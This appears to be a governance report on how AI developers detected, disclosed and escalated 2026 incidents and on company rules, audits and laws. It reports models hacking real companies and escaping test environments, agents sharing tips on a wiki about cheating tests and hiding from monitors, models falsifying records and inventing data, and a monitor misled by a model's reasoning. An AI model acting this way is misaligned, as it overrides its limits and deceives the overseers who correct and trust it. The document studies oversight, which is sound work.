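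Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain how this could happen. Real attackers use the internet, so some realistic tests need controlled access to it. Setups vary from test to test, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of tests before a model's release. Staff at each company could have honestly assured their managers that the setup was correct, even though the two companies had different setups in mind.

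Anthropic lists several checks that might have caught the problem, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. Either company could have made these checks. If each assumed that the other had, the tests may have been less safe than if one company had run them alone, knowing that nobody else would check.

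The developers have described the fault differently. Meta's spokesperson called it "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, mentioned the changes the contractor had since made to its testing. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's approach is probably the most useful one for a chief executive to encourage, because a developer that blames its contractor has less reason to ask why its own staff didn't check.

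Google and Meta also relied on Irregular to tell them about their own models' break-ins. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. So Google and Meta probably found out because OpenAI's admission had led Anthropic to search its files.

A contractor that works for several developers can spot a pattern that none of them could see alone, but it has a commercial reason to let each customer decide when to speak. Irregular, one such contractor, wrote that it had delayed its account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly.

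Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real website's address, and says that later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes Irregular's spokesperson calling Meta's case the "exact same" issue as Anthropic's. But Anthropic reported that each of its three July cases used a different scenario, so one matching name can't explain all of them. A critic quoted by The Record said that nothing in Irregular's post was "falsifiable by an outside reader" and objected that the company had given no dates and had not named anyone responsible for the repairs.

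### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic already had the evidence in its files. Its staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day they looked and had found all three incidents by the second. Gregory Allen, a former AI policy official at the US Department of Defense, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them."

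Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. The runs were also long, with Claude working for 10 to 34 hours in the cases Anthropic has described. Irregular says the trouble usually began late, often after hundreds of steps.

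Software can scan every run, but most of what a model does in a cybersecurity test looks like an attack because the test requires it to attack something. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of this legitimate activity, which makes a real break-in hard to pick out. However, when a test is supposed to be offline, any connection to a public internet address shows that something is wrong. The developers and Irregular could have looked for such connections without judging the model's behaviour.

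Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many security specialists would see the lapses as "sloppy". Security companies routinely test dangerous tools in isolated environments and are expected to make sure the isolation works. By that standard, the rarity of the break-ins is a poor excuse for not checking the connection, though it reasonably excuses not finding them in the transcripts.

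Anthropic's July search, which used an AI agent to look for the relevant transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August, and they included the January break-in. An Anthropic executive who said at the beginning of August that there had been three cases would have been honestly mistaken.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how often the search misses serious ones. A search that misses a fifth of serious cases would still have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of finding all four.

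A model used to check another model's records can also be misled by the reasoning it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the incident it considers most worrying. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to rule out real harm. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

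### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test was more at fault than the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it had no internet access and so mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September the company partly withdrew this explanation, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

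Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from various points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, and in July Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. In most of the repeated runs, that model kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

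An executive who relied on the July findings would therefore have known that the break-ins had happened but misunderstood what had gone wrong, and would have thought that fixing the internet connection was most of the remedy. Earlier test reports would not have corrected the mistake, because Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Google's explanation resembles the one that Anthropic revised. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised the companies were real, did them no harm, and did not behave in a misaligned way. Google may be right, and stopping three times is better evidence than stopping once. But its leaders would have more reason for confidence if their researchers had repeated the runs and Gemini had stopped each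 time.

Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR with fewer restrictions than the one at OpenAI. It was initially set to last eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR could examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic gave its employees permission to share confidential information with METR, so the investigators could ask managers what they knew, although Anthropic says the investigation is about the incidents, not its leaders.

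### Tens of thousands of cases under review

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In some, models had got around safeguards, left their test environments or tried to avoid monitoring, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites Axios's sources as saying that most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm.

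Some of these incidents occurred in tests designed to make a model misbehave. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a task it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts. A director who hears only the number of incidents can't tell whether the models have become worse or staff have run more tests and searched the records more carefully. The number of cases that affected someone outside the company would be more useful.

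The total also depends on what a company counts. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unanticipated ways, but it did not consider any of these interactions a breach.

The Axios figure partly supports OpenAI's hindsight defence over Hugging Face, because it suggests that strange behaviour was common. But the companies may have found many of these incidents only when they went back through their logs, and incidents that nobody had yet seen in June could not have distracted OpenAI's staff from the warning they received that month.

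*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already published six more incidents on 16 September. The earliest was from October, about 11 months before, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. In one case, models used an internal software repository as a message board. In another, models concealed mistakes and made up missing data while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol.

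OpenAI now allows any employee to flag a suspected incident. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. The Medicare incident would presumably have been one of these, so the new targets might not have shortened that delay.

### The German wiki

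The main question about the German wiki is why OpenAI didn't disclose what its staff apparently knew. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company's agents spent about two months exchanging advice on DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents, including tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

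The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. They inferred that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. This evidence is circumstantial, but unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the allegation, as Nolan reports it, was about executives. OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It did not say when it had learned about the wiki.

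If the employees are right, at least some executives knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. That would differ from the failing OpenAI described after Hugging Face, where the responsible leaders had not recognised the agents' message board. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. The date would be useful evidence, because OpenAI must have known about the incident by then.

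### Questions from legislators

After the Hugging Face break-in, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The question was good because anyone with access to OpenAI's records could later have checked a "yes" or "no" against them.

A refusal is much harder to interpret. The company may have been hiding the wiki, or its lawyers may have advised it to say little while several state attorneys general were taking an interest. The refusal is slightly suspicious, because a company that had searched thoroughly and found nothing would probably have been glad to say so. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November, but the new House does not meet until January 2027.

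Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 10 September. He sent Altman 16 questions about the break-in and OpenAI's response, with answers due by 1 October, and asked for a wide range of internal documents. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he called it "reckless" not to take stronger action once researchers knew what the agents were doing. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its published report.

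In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson told the press that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley had already found that report inadequate. If Altman has answered the 16 questions, his answers do not appear to be public.

Written questions are a weak test of what a chief executive knows, because staff and lawyers can draft the answers from records he has never seen. Full replies would show what OpenAI could find out by October, but they would not establish what Altman knew in June. Hawley's letter also requests documents, which would be more useful, but the company might withhold the most awkward ones unless the Senate issued a subpoena.

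Witnesses have less help when they answer in person, as Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, did in Sydney on 6 October, less than four weeks after OpenAI reported the Medicare incident to the government. OpenAI knew about the incident in August but didn't report it until 10 September. That delay is the most revealing part of the case because unread logs can't explain it, although the need to check the facts might. The important questions for Kwon are who learned of the incident in August, who decided when to tell the government, and when Altman heard. As a former general counsel, he is probably better placed to explain decisions about disclosure than what engineers saw in June.

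In late September, Altman offered a general explanation for such delays. He wrote on X that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked" and cited the "petabytes of agent activity logs" that the company had to understand. This is a plausible reason for discovering an incident late, but it is less convincing for the wiki, which employees say they had known about for weeks.

Congress used a better method in December, though its inquiry concerned the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China rather than a product failure. Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Huang. On 3 December Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee, where he acknowledged the smuggling he had long denied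 but said he could not recall when he had learned certain facts. One senator told him she did not know whether this was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence", according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Because the House sessions were closed, outsiders can't judge whether Teter contradicted Huang. KIOS and WKYU disagree about whether Huang mentioned one of the relevant facts on 1 December.

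A committee could question OpenAI about the June alert in the same way, asking Altman, Brockman, Stuckey and the on-call staff separately when each first heard that agents were exchanging messages and who told them. If two of them gave different dates, the committee would know which messages to demand. Matching answers would prove little, since colleagues can prepare together and may share a lawyer.

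## Company rules for sign-off and escalation, and how outsiders grade them

A committee that learned when each person at OpenAI first heard about the agents could compare those dates with the company's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on who assesses a model's risks, who accepts them and what the board receives. Most of these rules cover planned decisions, such as whether to release a model. An unexpected discovery, such as the message board that OpenAI's responders found in June 2026, has a less certain route to the company's leaders.

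### Anthropic's risk reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers catastrophic risks from the models the public can use and from some that only staff use. It passes through four stages:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
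3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report with these comments and approve it. They also make the final decision on any release or development plans that depend on it.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

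The directors therefore see the staff's criticism as well as the conclusion, which NASA's launch reviewers often did not. But they normally see it after the chief executive has decided. They and the Trust must approve a report in advance only when a "marginal risk" argument, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger because competitors' models already pose it, plays a major part in the decision. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether it does, so the chief executive and the officer presumably decide that first.

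At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete report, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a lightly redacted one. This is a useful check because an engineer who knows that a test went badly can object if the report relies on it. Until July, Anthropic promised in its policy to give the complete version to everyone with ordinary clearance. It narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

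Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a director. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, even those that prove unfounded, and hears promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to Anthropic (2026). Staff who are unsure may find this more useful, because they can ask without accusing a colleague.

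However, these channels are for reporting breaches of the policy, and strange behavior that a tester sees in a model is not necessarily a breach. The policy also covers only the most severe kinds of harm, so it would not cover a chatbot that flatters its users. And nobody at Anthropic could have reported Claude's break-ins in January and April through any channel, because nobody there had noticed them.

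### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the review of a model's risks to the Safety Advisory Group. The group reads the test results, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation. The decision is then made by "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster".

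The Safety and Security Committee sits above them. It has "visibility" into the process and can demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but only if the directors learn of it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a tester could find out that leadership had rejected the group's advice.

The two companies leave their chief executives similar freedom:

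| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee |
| Can they reject their staff's advice? | Yes, but the board and the Trust receive the internal comments | Yes, and they can decide without the advisory group |
| Must the board approve first? | Only when the marginal risk argument is important | No, but it can reverse the decision |

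OpenAI's framework is also narrow. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI published this version in the same month as the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but the framework did not require the advisory group to review that update for sycophancy.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team behind the framework in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The dispute matters because a committee of senior people can judge evidence only if someone produces it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews at each stage of a model's life.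 It said decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves someone to choose which decisions the group sees.

### The new escalation protocol

OpenAI already had a procedure for unexpected events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess each possible incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. The framework also mentions a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An agent that scans a network to cheat on a test could fall under either plan.

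In its August report on the break-in, OpenAI promised to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to the AI safety plan. The protocol has four parts:

- a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as getting around a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission, with a response for each level of severity;
- a procedure for handling warnings from both software and employees;
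- a list of the teams that must take part;
- "decision rights", which settle who can pause a test, isolate a system, tell outsiders who are affected or approve a restart.

OpenAI wrote that it was still developing the severity levels and did not publish the names or ranks of the people who hold the decision rights.

The rules for automated alerts are more specific. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These targets imply a pause within about an hour, but on 19 July OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test.

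Some evidence suggests that the early steps now work. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment. A case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI had not designed the system in response to it. A model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results appear in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

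OpenAI paused training after the September escape. Senior executives were presumably involved in such a large decision, so in at least one case a warning seems to have reached them quickly. In November the company introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which is listed among the announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page. It should help responders stop a test, but they still have to decide whether to stop it.

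### Following one report through the protocol

Suppose a tester at OpenAI is reading the records of a coding test on a Tuesday morning. She finds that an agent has saved a file in a shared software store, addressed to other agents, asking for a password. No alarm has gone off. Under the new protocol her discovery could still stop at six points:

| Stage | What should happen | How the warning could stop |
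|---|---|---|
| Report | She flags a possible incident | She takes it for a harmless shortcut, or mentions it only to her own team |
| Sorting | Staff classify it and rate its severity | They treat it as a fault in the software store and give it a low rating |
| Alert | The right teams hear about it | A low rating means that nobody is paged |
| Pause | The teams stop the test unless the alert is false | They decide that the behaviour is real but unimportant |
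| Restart | Someone with authority approves it | That person checks the repaired software but doesn't ask why the agent wanted a password |
| Leadership | The chief executive and the board committee learn what happened | Everyone below them considers the matter closed |

The protocol probably helps most at the sorting stage. The list of behaviours to escalate now includes agents coordinating without permission, so the tester's colleagues would not have to work out for themselves that the file matters. The list will help less with a behaviour that nobody at OpenAI has seen before.

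Read literally, the new rule would have required the responders who investigated the 27 June alert to pause the test if they had rated the alert as severe. They correctly identified the message board, so the alert was not a false positive. But someone in a hurry might count anything that looks harmless as a "false positive" and make the same decision as the responders did in June. OpenAI also wrote the 30-minute rule for its automated monitors, and it isn't clear that the deadline applies to a report from a person.

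The last stage is the least developed. OpenAI's August description contains no rule about which incidents must reach the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee, or how soon. The responders could handle the tester's discovery perfectly without Altman learning of it. That would be reasonable for a single odd file but less so for the fortieth in a month, and the company would need someone to keep count to know the difference.

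The company could find the weak points by planting realistic reports. If a safety team planted 20 over several months and 14 reached the right executive within a day, the executive would know that about three warnings in ten were getting lost or delayed. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework instead lowered the priority of safety drills in favor of having people continuously attack its models to find weaknesses. Those attacks test the models and their safeguards but not the managers, whom a drill would also test.

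### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that the other large American developers published in 2025 are less detailed about who informs whom. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sends plans for dangerous models to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, rather than to one named decision-maker. More people then know about a risk, but it can be harder to establish afterwards who accepted it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework leaves the decision to senior executives after a review by staff from several disciplines. xAI's Risk Management Framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers. Naming an owner is a good way to ensure that someone receives a warning, provided the owner has the authority to delay a release.

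### The case for internal auditors

In all these arrangements, the people who check the chief executive's information mostly work for the chief executive. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed a remedy from other industries in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the teams that build and run the product and manage its risks day to day. The second is specialists who advise and challenge those teams, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. The third is internal audit, whose staff report directly to the board on whether the first two lines work.

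Schuett argues for this third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Auditors could find weak practices that managers have missed or grown used to, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive complaints from staff who don't trust their managers. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's decision-making rules include such a function. Anthropic comes closer because about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, though the review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

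An auditor who doesn't understand machine learning could still do useful work by picking 30 closed incidents at random and checking whether everyone who should have heard about each one did. If 10% of all incidents hadn't reached everyone they should have, she would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the rate were only 1%, her chance would fall to 26%. She would miss anything that nobody had recorded as an incident, which may include the agent that an OpenAI team saw in May. To find such cases, she would have to interview testers or read the test records herself.

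Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers may come to control them, and that they can only catch bad practices they recognise. The last drawback is serious in AI, where few people can tell a weak evaluation from a strong one. An auditor with a background in finance could confirm that the chief executive signed a risk report, but might not notice that the tests behind it were too easy. Companies could reduce this problem by lending researchers to the audit team for a year, although a researcher who expects to return to her old department may hesitate to criticise it.

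Organisations can also learn to satisfy checks without improving the work. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that they often produce the records auditors want, which reassures everyone but changes little else. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows how this could happen. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. A checklist would record both as minor lapses. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could lead an executive to underestimate what a model can do.

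Banks had internal auditors and risk departments before the 2008 financial crisis, so the three lines are no guarantee. The proposal is still attractive because an auditor gives directors a second source inside the company. A director who hears about failures only from the chief executive cannot tell whether a quarter had few failures or whether they were badly reported.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

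In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's programme is better documented. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
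| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training | Narrower than METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The assessors get more access than outsiders normally have. Depending on the project, this includes access to unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers who work on them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises findings for both the company and the public.

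Their access to people is more limited. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx founded Nightingale, the group that had studied the agents on the German wiki. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

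Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessing teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A company with trade secrets has good reason to vet visitors, but if it can choose both the investigators and the witnesses, it could also keep out the people most likely to cause trouble.

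The publication terms are more encouraging. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The blogger thezvi, who sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and praises the choice of partners, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the assessors have no access to Slack and may talk only to colleagues on a list, and few employees work under such restrictions.

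Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement. Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, so its staff know the systems but may want to preserve the relationship.

Even with full access, outsiders would not have enough time to read everything themselves. The investigators who examined the Hugging Face agents had to leave much of the reading to AI tools. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the tools' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Alan Chan, of the research institute GovAI, made a similar complaint in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). He also argued that outsiders cannot rely on the companies' own accounts, because models used inside a company may run without the public version's safeguards.

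The assessors are studying models, tests and monitoring. Their reports may show that a safeguard failed and that OpenAI's records contained signs of it. To find out which executives saw those signs, someone would need the messages and unapproved conversations that the current terms restrict.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the best-known comparison of the companies' rules, the AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collect public documents, press reports and companies' answers to a survey. A panel of outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then grades each company in six areas, one of which is governance and accountability.

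In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received an A− for governance and accountability, OpenAI and xAI a C−, Google DeepMind a D and Meta a D−. These grades draw on a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated people who spoke out. OpenAI was then the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Five of the eight answered the survey, while Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

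The grades help readers compare how well different companies protect their engineers. But they depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and a company can earn credit for a good policy before anyone has used it. Both editions also came out before the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic's A− may have been a fair grade for its rules, but the company still overlooked its own models' break-ins for months.

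No part of the index measures what leaders know. A policy team can complete the survey without consulting the chief executive, and a published reporting channel doesn't show whether any report has reached the company's leaders. Graders could learn more about this by asking each company for three dates for every serious incident: when an employee first noticed something, when the chief executive heard and when the board heard. For the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has published the first date, about 26 May, but not the other two.

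## Laws that make senior people answerable for what they know

OpenAI can keep the other two dates private because it writes its own disclosure policy. Legislators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have since given the largest AI developers legal duties that the companies cannot change. These laws mostly bind companies, although some specify what a company must tell its directors. The rules that make individuals answerable are older and come from company law and finance.

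### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the framework must cover internal governance, the response to serious incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that it gets around the company's oversight.

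A developer that fails to follow its own framework, which used to be voluntary, now breaks the law and can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The law defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The law does not cover a chatbot that flatters its users or invents references.

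SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their framework. The law would not cover the forecasts about hallucination or Musk's statement about naked images of children, since none of them concerned catastrophic risk.

The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive tells an audience that none of her company's models has ever deceived its monitors, unaware that an engineer recorded such a case a month earlier. She spoke in good faith, but a court might still think it unreasonable to make such a sweeping claim without checking. Even if the state won, the company would pay the penalty, rather than the chief executive.

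### Whistleblowers and the anonymous channel

SB 53 also bars a developer from punishing some employees who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

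These protections apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who hears about a dangerous test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is such a danger or violation, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update her monthly on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, according to the state's Labor Code as published by FindLaw.

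Under the one exception to the quarterly rule, a company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. But the law doesn't expressly forbid sharing it, so a careless company could still reveal who complained if only one person could have written the report. The law also doesn't specify whether directors should see the original report or a summary. A manager who turned "the agents are getting out" into "a concern about test settings" might satisfy the quarterly rule while hiding the problem.

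### Would OpenAI's directors have heard before July?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble with its agents on about 26 May, 27 June and 5 July 2026, and the agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. Suppose that someone had reported each sign through the California channel on the day, and that OpenAI briefed its directors every 91 days. Without knowing the dates of the briefings, an outsider could estimate the chance that one fell in time:

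| Sign | Chance of a briefing before 1 July | Chance of a briefing before 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 38% | 49% |
| 27 June | 3% | 14% |
| 5 July | None | 5% |

The wait could lawfully have been much longer. If "each quarter" means each calendar quarter, OpenAI could have briefed its directors in April and not again until 30 September, 127 days after the May sighting. A quarterly meeting is frequent enough for complaints about a company's habits, but far too slow for an agent already moving around a network.

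The table also depends on somebody having made a report, which is doubtful. The team that saw an agent using a message board in May might not have included a covered employee. Even if it did, that employee would have needed to believe that the behaviour posed a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, or that OpenAI was breaking the law. The on-call staff in June evidently did not think so, and the responders in July probably thought they had dealt with the problem. So directors probably would not have learned of any of these signs through the channel before July.

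The channel is better suited to the two employees who emailed executives months before the break-in about poor monitoring during tests. Either could have used it if they were a covered employee and believed that the monitoring broke OpenAI's published framework. A report made between January and March would have had to reach the directors by the end of June, but one made in April or later could have waited until September. No public account establishes when the emails were sent or whether either employee also used the channel.

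SB 53 separately requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could argue that this part applied to OpenAI's agents, because they had falsified parts of some records and the test was meant to provoke hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small. Any report would go to the state, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to send a copy to its directors.

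### The EU's code of practice

The EU has gone further in specifying who inside a company should be responsible. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply by other appropriate methods, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

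The chapter on safety and security refers to a company's "management body". The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines this as the organ that runs the company and supervises how executives run it. In an American company, those jobs belong roughly to the top executives and the board. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility as follows:

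| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board or another independent body |
| Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
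| Assuring the board that the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to Schuett's three lines of defence. A company that follows the whole table is presumed to comply, though it can try to justify a different arrangement. The rule that the monitoring executive can't also run research or products may be the most useful detail, because an executive who is responsible for a launch date has a reason to hope the monitors find nothing.

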